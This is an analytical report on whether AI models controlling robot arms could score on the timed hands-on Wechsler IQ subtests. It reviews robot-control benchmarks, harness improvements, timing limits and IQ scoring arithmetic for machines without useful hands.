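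A short description can't capture the path of a tangled line. Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a puzzle in which three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's line as going left, curving down along the outside, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin. That line leads to the blue bin. The model had switched to another line at a crossing, and it made the opposite mistake with the apple core.

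Errors of this kind add up quickly. If a model stays on the right line at each crossing with probability *p*, and the crossings are independent, its chance of reaching the right end after *k* crossings is

$$P = p^k$$

With *p* = 0.9 and ten crossings, the chance is about 35%. But in a matrix puzzle, the model can compare several rows, and a mistake about one shape often shows up as a break in the pattern.

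Answer options also make matrices easier. If a model really solves a share *s* of the puzzles and guesses among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{n}$$

A model that can solve half of a set of puzzles with six options would get about 58% right if it guessed on the rest. People guess too, and the norms of a multiple-choice test already allow for that. The options help a model more by limiting how much it has to see. If they differ in colour and number, it can choose correctly even if it has misjudged the exact angle of a shape. Someone counting blocks without options has to give the exact number. About two-thirds of the questions in BabyVision and all of those in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* have no options.

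Chen and colleagues think the main problem is translating pictures into language. A person can compare two outlines directly, whereas the model describes each one and loses detail. Some of their own evidence is hard to reconcile with this. They also gave many of the tasks to three image generators, which could draw the solution onto the picture instead of describing it. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3%, and none solved any of the maze or line-following tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because these are different models and drawing a whole route is harder than naming its end. Still, it suggests that some of the necessary detail is already missing before the model puts anything into words.

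*VRIQ* (2026), another benchmark of IQ-style visual puzzles, likewise attributes most failures to perception, even in models with visual tools. This result and the error analysis by Guo and colleagues support the conclusion that weak vision currently limits models more than weak reasoning does.

### Seeing real cubes

The printed patterns in Block Design resemble matrix puzzles more than tangled lines. Most items have at most nine squares, and each square has one of six appearances, so a short phrase such as "top left, divided, red at the lower right" fully describes a square. The very low scores for counting blocks are also less relevant here, because the finished design is a single layer of cubes with none hidden. A model that can read matrix puzzles from images should be able to read most of these patterns.

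It does have to read them very accurately. To get all nine squares right 95% of the time, assuming independent errors, a model needs an accuracy per square of

$$0.95^{1/9} \approx 0.994$$

The most likely mistake is confusing the four orientations of a divided face. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 55% of the rotation patterns and 40% of the mirror patterns. The robot would also have to compare its finished design with the printed one, which is similar to finding the figure that differs. A short program could do much of this by measuring the colour at a few points in each square.

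Real cubes pose problems that a printed page doesn't. From an angle, the camera sees the sides of a cube as well as its top, and a white top next to a red side can look like a divided face. A camera directly overhead would mostly solve that problem but would make it harder to judge height. The robot must also judge how far away a cube is and whether it will fit into a gap, and models often misjudge depth and fit in photographs. A second camera or a depth sensor can measure distance directly, so the depth errors that Guo and colleagues found don't have to limit a robot.

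The system must also find the loose cubes on the table. Roboflow's *Claude Opus 5 vs Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a comparison by a company that sells computer-vision software, gives the two models scores of 54.4 and 76.7 for locating objects and 70.3 and 81.1 for counting them. Nine identical cubes on a clear table should be easier to find than the objects in a mixed set of photographs, but the scores are too low to assume that a general model will always find every cube.

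Speed may be a bigger problem than accuracy. In Roboflow's tests, Claude Opus 5 took an average of 8.2 seconds per image and Qwen3.8 Max took 18.9. If a robot checked its work after placing each of nine cubes, processing the images would take Claude Opus 5 about 74 of the 120 seconds that the WAIS-R allowed for a nine-cube pattern. Qwen3.8 Max would need about 170 seconds, more than the time limit. To save time, the robot could check less often, or use a general model to read the pattern once and a small, fast program to track the cubes.

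## Trials of AI models controlling robots

After recognizing a Block Design pattern, a robot still has to pick up the cubes and put them in the right places. Two kinds of AI model can now direct these movements. A robot policy is a fairly small model, trained on recordings of robots doing tasks, that turns camera images directly into movements. A general language model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also use camera images to choose where the robot's hand should go next, without extra training for the robot. General models usually failed at this until the summer of 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra outscored every publicly listed policy on a large simulated benchmark, although it completed less than a quarter of the trials.

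### Putting a block in a bowl

Most robot policies today are vision-language-action models. Engineers make one by taking a language model that can process images and training it further on robot demonstrations. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, Google researchers built the first one, RT-2, in 2023 with 130,000 demonstrations. It output the gripper's position and rotation as numbers. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced only one to three commands a second. Newer policies are smaller and faster. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to generate the commands for one second of movement.

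Suppose the task is to put a red block in a bowl. A policy like π0 receives the instruction and the current camera images and outputs the next second of movement, which takes the gripper towards the block. The robot makes the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. The output includes how wide the gripper should open, so grasping needs no separate step. The gripper closes when the images resemble those in which grippers closed during training. A ten-second task takes about ten cycles and less than a second of computing.

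A general model does the same task in larger steps. With the harness that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the cycle would run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, one image from a head camera, one from each wrist, and the measured positions of both arms.
2. The model estimates from the images where the block is. It requests a gripper position just above the block, with the gripper open.
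3. Conventional software checks the request and calculates how each joint must turn. If it rejects the request, the model gets an error message and tries again. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model receives new images and the distance by which the gripper missed its target.
4. The model requests a position around the block with the gripper closed. The arm moves down first, and the gripper closes afterwards.
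5. If the new images show the block in the gripper, the model moves it over the bowl and opens the gripper. If not, it can try the grasp again.

The researchers gave the model no ready-made "pick up" command, because that would have done part of the task for it. The model chooses every position itself, but it has to pause to reason before each one. In August 2026 the company Generalist showed its policy removing a piece of paper that covered a bowl and then putting a block in the bowl. The next day Robocurve, an independent testing company, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to do the same task by controlling the robot directly. Claude took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for Generalist's policy.

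Language models can also control robots less directly. In Google's SayCan system from 2022, a language model broke an instruction such as "clean up the spill" into steps, and other software carried them out. In tests from July 2026, Anthropic gave models several kinds of control, from setting the force of each motor to writing control programs to giving high-level instructions to a trained policy. A report that a language model "controlled a robot" therefore means little unless readers know which of these jobs the model did.

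### The Robot Olympics

Roboticists have long noticed a pattern called Moravec's paradox, in which many tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. For example, a computer can choose a winning chess move much more easily than it can pick up the piece. IQ tests include both kinds of task. Most adults find it harder to define an obscure word than to draw a small symbol in a box.

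Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains the paradox partly by evolution. Human ancestors needed skilled hands every day but rarely needed calculus, so people use their hands well without noticing how hard it is. The company also cites a shortage of data. Nobody writes instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because people already know how and can't fully put it into words, so a model that learns from web pages learns little about it.

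If the problem is missing data, recordings of robots should help. Physical Intelligence tried this on the "Robot Olympics", a set of household tasks that Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post. Each of the five events has a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The company trained its policy π0.6 further for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. Its robots did the gold task in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key, and washing a greasy pan. In the laundry event, a robot did the silver task, turning a sock inside out, but could not attempt the gold task, which involved a dress shirt, because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

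On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model for the same tasks, without π0.6's earlier robot training. This model never succeeded and got 9% of the way on average.

The company ran its own test, but someone else had chosen the tasks, which makes the result more convincing than a typical demonstration video. The robots still fell far short of what an IQ test requires. An examiner demonstrates Block Design in a minute or two, whereas these robots needed hours of recordings for each new task and then failed about half the time. In August 2026 Generalist and another company, Skild, presented policies that could do a task after a single human demonstration. But as Understanding Robots points out, hardly anyone outside the leading American robotics companies has tested their models,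 so the main evidence is the companies' own videos and blog posts.

### General models before September 2026

In 2025, general models had trouble controlling even a robot without an arm. *Butter-Bench* (2025), from the company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a stereo camera. A model could command it to drive forward, turn, go to a set of coordinates or take a picture, and conventional software did the rest. Jacobs writes in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the six tasks were parts of passing someone the butter, such as working out which delivered package most likely contained it.

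Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with a 40% success rate, compared with 95% for people controlling the robot under the same conditions. One model just turned the robot in place several times. The robot had no hands, so poor dexterity cannot explain these failures. The models had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next.

Controlling an arm directly was harder still. *Understanding Robots* reports that on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated arm tasks, the best general model in Anthropic's July 2026 tests succeeded 5.5% of the time. MolmoAct, a policy trained for robot control, scored 86%.

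*BuilderBench* (2025), a benchmark from Princeton University, tests whether a model can plan a structure made of blocks when most of the seeing and moving is done for it. The benchmark uses a simulated robot arm and more than 50 target structures. The model receives the exact position of every cube as text and has a ready-made command for picking up a cube and placing it elsewhere. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, describes tests of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models built many of the easy structures, some with as many as nine cubes, but failed the hard ones.

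One hard structure is a T made of three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. Each cube is 4 cm wide. The centre of each upper cube must be 2 cm from the centre of the lower cube, which is exactly where the lower cube ends, so the upper cubes tend to fall off. The solution is to turn the lower cube by 45 degrees. Its corners then point towards the two sides and reach

$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{2} \approx 2.83 \text{ cm}$$

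from its centre, far enough to support both upper cubes. Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts and wrote notes between them. It correctly noted that the first upper cube had slid off, but then planned to place the same cubes in the same way, on the theory that they would steady each other once both were there.

Balance doesn't matter in Block Design, because all the cubes lie flat on the table. A more relevant failure occurred when Claude tried to place four cubes in a tight square and the gripper kept hitting cubes already in place. A person would put the last cube down nearby and slide it in with a fingertip, but the models rarely nudged anything. Programmers could add a "slide" command fairly easily, so this weakness seems less serious than the failure to find the 45-degree solution, though Block Design doesn't require that solution.

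### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (2026) is a benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the cycle described above to run GPT-6 Astra on the simulated tasks, which are all for a two-armed robot. The model attempted each task 50 times, with the objects in different places, for a total of 2,100 trials. They compared it with the 40 policies on the public leaderboard, of which DM0.5 was the best. The table shows the percentage of trials that each completed.

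| Group of tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Average of the five groups | 22.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-6 Astra came first overall but was behind DM0.5 in three of the five task groups. Its lead depends on the open-ended tasks, which DM0.5 almost always failed. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.7% and GPT-6 Astra 20.4%. Understanding Robots similarly says that adding a few more tasks that required precision could have put a policy in first place.

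GPT-6 Astra's performance varied widely across tasks with blocks. It stacked blocks according to a written instruction in 40% of trials, while no policy managed more than 2.7%. It lined up blocks correctly in half of its trials, while the policies never succeeded. But it built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, the arm knocked over the existing tower while reaching for the next block. Block Design requires working out where blocks should go, which GPT-6 Astra did well, and getting them there without an accident, which it did poorly.

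Two other language models did far worse than GPT-6 Astra with the same software. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of trials and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.9%. The software for moving the arms therefore cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result, and the result does not apply to language models in general. The comparison with policies is less well controlled, because the language models received a text describing each task and its scoring stages and the policies did not.

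Zhang and colleagues also tried a real robot, but unsafe movements damaged equipment, so they use those trials only for examples. The leaderboard contains few models from the leading American robotics companies, so a model that is "ahead of every public policy" may not be ahead of the best policy in existence.

The same model did much better on another simulated benchmark, RoboMME, whose tasks require the robot to remember something. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 737 of 800 RoboMME trials. That is 92.1%, compared with 38.7% on RoboDojo's memory tasks. People had scored 90.5% on RoboMME, but with different controls, so the model's small lead means little. On a peg-insertion task, the model succeeded 92% of the time and people 98%.

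The two memory scores differ too much for either to represent robot memory in general. But RoboMME shows that a general model can reach human accuracy on some arm tasks when time is not a factor. The model needed about nine or ten decisions per trial, and the simulation paused during each one.

### The same model with better software

Part of GPT-6 Astra's weakness on RoboDojo came from the harness. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started with the official harness and changed one thing at a time. To save money, they used 111 trials covering all 42 tasks. In the table, each row includes the changes from the rows above it, scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks, and costs are minimum estimates.

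| Change to the harness | Score | Trials completed | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 | 22.5% | not reported |
| Keep every earlier image in the trial | 34.7 | 27.1% | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after 0.8 seconds for a new look | 38.0 | 31.0% | $4.94 |
| Report the grippers' own readings | 39.8 | 33.3% | $5.51 |
| Add estimated depth | 42.4 | 35.4% | $7.74 |
| Let the model calculate 3D positions with code, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 43.3% | $12.53 |

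The official harness kept only the two latest sets of images, so a model could lose sight of an object that the arm had since covered. The harness also carried out every planned movement to the end. The planning software occasionally produced a wild swing of the arm, and the model saw the result only after the swing had finished. With the 0.8-second limit, the model could stop a bad movement early.

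Guo and colleagues had found that models often misjudge distances in photographs, and depth images helped with this problem. In a set of 42 trials, the gripper closed on nothing 41 times without depth images and 16 times with them. They helped even when a program estimated depth from ordinary camera images and was wrong by tens of centimetres, perhaps because the estimates still showed which objects were in front of which. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to high left the score about the same (38.0 at medium, 37.4 at high) and made each trial slightly more expensive.

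The changes added 20.6 points without altering the model, and this gain was about five times GPT-6 Astra's original lead over DM0.5 in score. A ranking of models on a robot benchmark therefore partly reflects the software around them. Wang and colleagues chose which changes to keep using results from the same 111 trials, so the final score of 50.3 is probably somewhat too high for new trials, but the gain is too large to dismiss. Most of the remaining failures were specific to one task, such as an object that slipped out of the gripper. Fixing these one by one would come close to preparing the model for the test questions.

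### Tests on real arms

Simulated objects do not slip or stick exactly as real ones do, so success in simulation may not carry over to real objects. Two founders started Robocurve in 2026 to run independent tests on real hardware, according to *Robocurve*, a profile by the company's investor, Y Combinator. In the company's early trials, Claude Fable 5 controlled a pair of robot arms well enough to do some simple tasks, and sometimes did better than freely available policies.

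GPT-6 Astra then brought a "huge jump", co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots. It succeeded in putting a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Fable 5. This is the most direct evidence that a general model can pick up a real block and put it somewhere. Block Design requires more precision, however, because each cube has to lie flat against its neighbours with the right face up, while a block can land anywhere in a bowl and at any angle.

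Robocurve later tested how much the controls matter on real hardware. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Astra had to stand three bottles upright in ten trials with the original controls and ten with new ones. The new controls let the model set the speed of a movement and send several commands at once, so the robot no longer had to wait for the model's next answer after every step.

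| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the two sets of controls were equally good, a difference in successes this large would occur only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. The time saved is just as important. The arms had apparently spent most of the first 16 minutes waiting, which better software can fix. But four minutes for three bottles is still 80 seconds per bottle, many times longer than a person would take.

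Tests on real robots have few trials because people have to put everything back after each attempt. According to Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph needed six robots and a day and a half to complete 160 trials; a language model can answer 160 written questions in minutes.

### A simulated humanoid

Laurente-Ticong's article also describes a robotics test published on 25 November 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company best known for ranking language models. Nine models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate program kept it from falling over. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, during which it could save instructions for itself. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, with the rooms and lighting changed.

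OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, scored 46.1. The scores include partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra fully completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor.

The models' main weakness was picking things up. No model put any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without using its fingers. A model can therefore get a high total score on this test while almost never grasping anything, whereas a person taking an IQ test grasps cubes and pencils. Using an abacus does require moving a small object to the right place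 with a finger, which is some evidence of fine positioning.

Three days later, another simulated test ranked the models differently. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news report, describes the first results of Robots' Last Exam, which consists of complete jobs such as preparing a drink in a café. In one version, the models controlled floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 5 of 16 jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one. When the models had to control a simulated robot with a body and two arms, none of the nine models finished any.

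The robot's arms and body made the jobs harder because a real arm can't reach every point from every angle. The length of a job also mattered because errors add up over its steps unless the robot notices and corrects them. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 46 of 80 short tasks, each with the objects already prepared.

### The case against direct control

Many roboticists doubt that general models will replace robot-control policies. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that GPT-6 Astra is too slow and cannot react to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on a robot's own computer. The largest widely used policies have about 15 billion parameters, while outside estimates for GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions. A robot that relied on it would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

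The figures on speed support Shen. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot reports that 30 seconds of walking by a simulated humanoid took 250 calls to the model, at an average of about 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulation had to be paused during each call, whereas a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

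Shen's objection about sudden changes matters much less for Block Design than for walking or catching, because the cubes stay where they are while the model computes its next move. The test is still timed, but Robocurve's bottle experiment shows that better controls can remove much of the delay. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks it is "totally possible" that one large model will both reason well and produce good movements. No test so far has shown a general model doing both at the speed of a policy.

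A system can also divide the work, with a general model deciding what to do and a policy making the movements. Epoch AI, a research institute, expects general models to play a growing part in understanding a task, deciding where objects belong and keeping track of progress. Zhang and colleagues think robots still need fast, precise policies, even though GPT-6 Astra came first on their benchmark.

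Galbot tried such a combination, in which GPT-6 Astra corrected the choice of target and moved the gripper into a good starting position before Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. With a many-fingered hand, a similar combination succeeded in five of ten trials after learning from earlier attempts. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the fingers by itself, it had trouble coordinating their contact with an object it was holding. A person uses this kind of coordination to roll a cube between the fingers until the right face comes up. A robot with a simple gripper would have to put the cube down and pick it up again from another side.

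## The timed hands-on subtests and the full-scale score

No published study gives a scaled score for a robot on Block Design, Coding or Symbol Search, so any estimate must be inferred from how robots perform on other tasks. Those results suggest that a general model controlling a robot arm directly would get about the lowest possible score on all three, mainly because it would run out of time. It could still get a full-scale IQ near 100, because high scores on the verbal and memory subtests would make up for the low ones.

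### Reading, turning and placing the cubes

To copy a Block Design pattern, a robot has to read the picture, choose a face for each square, turn the cubes that show the wrong face, put them in place and check the result. A current model could probably do the first two steps from a single image, since each square can look only six ways. In Roboflow's tests, Claude Opus 5 took about eight seconds per image.

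A robot with a simple gripper needs at most one extra grasp per cube to turn the right face up. The rules tell the examiner to lay the cubes out with a variety of faces on top. Ryan, Swopes-Willhite and colleagues (2015), in *WAIS-IV administration errors*, studied what happens when an examiner instead presents every cube with a red face up. Suppose the robot needs a red face and the cube has some other face on top. Only one of the cube's two red faces can be underneath, so at least one is on a side, and a single quarter-turn brings it up.

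Placing the cubes is the step most likely to go wrong. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that on RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly at precise movements.

Small error rates add up here too. Suppose a robot placed each cube correctly 95% of the time, which was GPT-6 Astra's success rate at the easier task of putting a block in a bowl. If its errors were independent, it would get only 81% of four-cube designs and 63% of nine-cube designs right. It could do better by correcting its mistakes, but every correction takes time. *Looking Ahead* notes that psychologists can calculate supplementary scores for partial accuracy. These would show more about a robot's ability than the standard score does, but they don't count towards an IQ.

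### Which designs would earn nothing

A rough formula for the time a robot needs is

$$T = r + c\,(n + k)$$

where *r* is the time to read the picture, *c* is the time per grasp, *n* is the number of cubes and *k* is the number of extra grasps for turning them. The older WAIS-R is useful here because its limits are public. As *Visuospatial characteristics of an elderly Chinese population* describes it, the subtest has six four-cube designs with a limit of 60 seconds and four nine-cube designs with a limit of 120 seconds.

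If the robot reads the picture in eight seconds and never has to turn a cube, it can spend up to 13 seconds on each cube of a four-cube design and about 12 seconds on each cube of a nine-cube design. These limits are so close that, at almost any speed, the robot will finish either all ten designs in time or none of them. At ten seconds per cube it can finish them all, but at 15 seconds it gets no points, however accurately it builds the designs.

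The next table applies the speeds of some real robots to these designs. It leaves out the time for reading the picture and turning cubes, so it makes the robots look slightly faster than they would be. The bottle times come from the Robocurve experiment that Laurente-Ticong reported, and the other two come from the demonstrations in which a robot uncovered a bowl and put a block in it.

| Robot and task | Time per object | Four cubes (limit 1 min) | Nine cubes (limit 2 min) |
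|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's policy, block in a bowl | 7 s | 28 s | 63 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, bottles, new controls | 80 s | 5 min 20 s | 12 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, bottles, original controls | 5 min 32 s | 22 min | 50 min |
| Claude Opus 5, block in a bowl | 7 min | 28 min | 63 min |

At the speeds in the last three rows, every design would score zero just for being late. Even with the new controls, GPT-6 Astra would have to work five to six times as fast to meet the time limits. Without limits, it would need 80 minutes to place the 60 cubes in all ten designs. The WAIS-IV version takes a healthy person no more than 15 minutes on average, according to PhenX Toolkit. With the limits in place, the examiner would stop before the tenth design, because Wechsler subtests end after a few failures in a row.

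The trained policy in the first row is barely fast enough. If it took cubes at random from an evenly mixed pile, about two-thirds would need turning. A four-cube design would then take about 55 seconds and a nine-cube design about 113 seconds, including eight seconds for a general model to read the picture. The seven seconds also included removing a piece of paper from the bowl, so the policy might need less time for a single cube. But nobody seems to have tested whether such a policy can line up nine cubes accurately at this speed.

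As of late 2026, the best estimate for a general model that directs every movement is therefore a scaled score of 1. A general model paired with a fast policy trained on cubes might do much better, but there is too little evidence to estimate its score. Finishing only the four-cube designs would probably not earn an average score, since they are worth 24 of the 48 points in this version of the WAIS-R. Pearson's specimen examinee earned 31 points, and even that would be below average for a young adult.

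### Writing symbols and marking rows

A robot that took 80 seconds per symbol in Coding, the time GPT-6 Astra took per bottle, would fill in one box before time ran out, while the specimen examinee filled in 62.

There is little evidence of how well general models can use a pencil. The closest example is in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and a set of paintbrushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five iterations. The model can evidently turn a picture into brushstrokes, but in the Coding subtest, the test-taker must draw small, legible symbols and can't improve them over five rounds.

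The model's pauses between movements would also lower its score. If it paused for five seconds before each symbol, it would fill in at most 24 boxes, even if it drew each symbol instantly. That is well short of 62, so its scaled score would be very low.

Better software could help more with Coding than with Block Design, because nothing on the page moves. A model could read the key and all the boxes at once, then send the arm every pencil stroke in one list of commands. If it spent 20 seconds on reading and planning, the arm would have 100 seconds to draw 62 symbols, or about 1.6 seconds each. A good arm could plausibly work that fast, but if the page slipped or the pencil pressed too lightly, the robot would spoil the rest of the page unless it looked again.

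Symbol Search requires less hand control, since each answer is a single slash mark, as Ryan and colleagues describe. It may be harder visually, since the best model in BabyVision found identical figures only 15% of the time. A short program that compares the shapes pixel by pixel might solve this problem, if the model is allowed to use one. As with Coding, a model that directed each mark separately would probably get a scaled score of 1, while one that planned the whole page in advance could get almost anything from 1 to 19, a range that only a trial could narrow.

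### Machines built for one job

Machines built for a single task can be faster than a slow general model. In 2025 a machine built by students at Purdue University solved a scrambled Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, less time than a blink. Robot arms have assembled toy-brick models from digital plans. A pen plotter, which moves a pen along rails under computer control, could easily beat people at Coding once it knew which symbols to draw. If each symbol needed two centimetres of line, the pen moved at ten centimetres a second, and lifting it and moving to the next box took 0.3 seconds, the plotter would take half a second per symbol and draw 62 symbols in 31 seconds.

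These machines show that motors are fast enough for the Wechsler time limits, but not that an AI system could get an average score. People have already done much of the task for them. In the Rubik's Cube machine, the cube sits between motors that turn its faces, so the machine never has to find or pick up a loose cube. Toy bricks lock together, whereas Wechsler cubes slide when a gripper bumps them. A plotter holds its pen in a clamp and needs somebody to line up the page.

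Industrial robots have the same limitation. Epoch AI excluded most of them from its assessment of autonomous robots because they follow scripted routines or a person controls them remotely. An engineer could also script Block Design, much as PERI's builders did. A modern arm would probably run the script within the time limits, but the result would mainly measure how well the engineer had prepared.

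Engineers could also connect a general model to a plotter for Coding and to a cube-placing machine for Block Design. Whether this should count is partly a matter of definition, since engineers design every robot's body. But a person takes every subtest with the same two hands, after a short explanation from the examiner. A robot's score would be more comparable with a human's if a single robot took the whole battery under the same conditions, without new parts or programs between subtests, which none of these fast machines comes close to doing.

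### An average IQ without useful hands

Of the ten subtests in the WAIS-IV full-scale IQ, five are verbal and memory tasks, and the other five require sight, hands or both. Suppose a machine gets the highest scaled score, 19, on each of the first five and the lowest, 1, on each of the others:

$$5 \times 19 + 5 \times 1 = 100$$

An average person who scores 10 on each of the ten subtests also gets a total of 100, so this machine would have a full-scale IQ of about 100 even though it couldn't see the pictures properly or handle the cubes.

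For other totals, the examiner uses Pearson's conversion tables. A standard formula gives a good approximation. If *n* subtests have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, the standard deviation of their total *S* is

$$\sigma_S = 3\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}$$

and the IQ is about

$$IQ \approx 100 + 15 \times \frac{S - 10n}{\sigma_S}$$

The correlation matters because a higher one spreads people's totals out more. With *ρ* = 0.5, the formula converts the specimen examinee's total of 82 on seven subtests to 111, as Pearson's table does. It also matches a sample report from Wake Tech, an American community college, in which a total of 67 on seven subtests of the children's test gives an IQ of 97.

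The table below applies this formula to the imaginary machine and to two of the models in the 2024 WAIS-IV study. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reported that one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14 on Similarities and 19 on both Vocabulary and Information. Neither model took Block Design, Coding or Symbol Search, so the calculation gives them the minimum score of 1 on each.

| | Total of ten WAIS-IV scores | Estimated IQ | Total of seven WAIS-5 scores | Estimated IQ |
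|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary machine | 100 | 100 | 61 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 | 101 | 70 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91 | 94 | 53 | 84 |

On these assumptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would already have had an average full-scale IQ in 2024, even if it had placed no cubes correctly. The WAIS-5 estimates are less certain because they combine scores from the older edition and use the sequencing part of its Digit Span subtest in place of the new Digit Sequencing subtest.

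The newer edition is harder for this kind of machine because only three of its seven core subtests are verbal or memory tasks. The imaginary machine gets 57 points on those three and 4 on the rest. Its estimated IQ is 91, just inside the average range but below the midpoint of 100. To reach 100 without useful hands, a machine with the same 57 points would need a total of 11 points from Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights, or slightly more than half the average score on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 18, and newer models are much better at similar puzzles.

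The official scoring rules could prevent a machine from receiving a full-scale IQ. A scaled score of 1 can mean that a person earned a few points or none, and the examiner has to treat these cases differently. Under the rule usually taught for the fourth editions of the Wechsler tests, an examiner doesn't calculate a full-scale IQ if the raw scores on both speed subtests are zero. If this rule applies, a machine with no hands wouldn't receive a full-scale IQ, whatever its scaled scores add up to. But a robot that drew one correct symbol in two minutes would have a raw score of 1 on Coding, and the examiner could then calculate its IQ. Pearson sells the manuals only to qualified users, and anyone scoring a machine would need to check the exact wording for the edition they use.

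The perceptual subtests are less likely to have this problem. *Age-group differences in speech identification despite matched audiometrically normal hearing* describes a short Wechsler test in which each Matrix Reasoning item has five answer choices, so even a machine that can't see the items could earn a few points by guessing.

If a machine reached an IQ of 100 this way, the score would describe its abilities poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal index was 64 points higher than its perceptual one, and only 0.2% of the people in the norm sample had a gap that large. A person with an average IQ usually scores near average on most of the tasks, but this model's IQ would be the average of excellent scores and terrible ones. The model would match average humans by the loosest standard, its total score, but not by the stricter standard of an average score on every subtest.

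### Scoring without motor tasks

When a person can't use their hands well, psychologists can replace a subtest, estimate the missing score from the others, or use a composite score that leaves out the motor tasks.

According to a table from Pearson (2020), an examiner who can't give Block Design on the WAIS-IV can replace it with Figure Weights or Picture Completion and still calculate a full-scale IQ. If the speed subtests are missing too, the examiner can't calculate a full-scale IQ but can use the General Ability Index, which combines the verbal and perceptual subtests. The children's scale also has a Nonmotor Full Scale Score, which replaces Block Design with a multiple-choice version and the pencil tasks with Naming Speed Quantity, in which the child names quantities aloud.

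Prorating, or estimating missing scores, is the riskiest method. The examiner scales up the total of the available scores as if the person had done equally well on the missing subtests. Olivier, Golden and colleagues (2013) found in *WAIS-IV index and full scale intelligence quotient score* that most combinations of omitted memory and speed subtests inflated the full-scale IQ. The only safe omissions were Digit Span alone and Symbol Search alone.

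For AI models, prorating can inflate the IQ much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's seven available scores add up to 98. Prorated to ten subtests, the total would be 140, which gives an estimated IQ of 127 instead of 101. The rules rightly don't allow this much prorating. The calculation assumes the model would have been as good at stacking cubes and writing symbols as it was, on average, at defining words, repeating digits and solving puzzles.

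With Figure Weights in place of Block Design, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have a General Ability Index of about 113, 12 points above its estimated full-scale IQ. GPT-4 Turbo would get 91, slightly below its estimated IQ of 94, because the index leaves out the memory subtests, which were its best, as well as the speed subtests.

The case for giving a machine the same allowances as a person is that IQ tests aren't supposed to measure hand skills. Pearson's *Test Framework and Revisions* explains that the company dropped Object Assembly, the jigsaw-like subtest, from the WAIS-IV partly because scores depended on motor performance and partly to rely less on time bonuses. If a paralysed person can show spatial reasoning by choosing the right picture, it seems arbitrary to require a machine to use a gripper.

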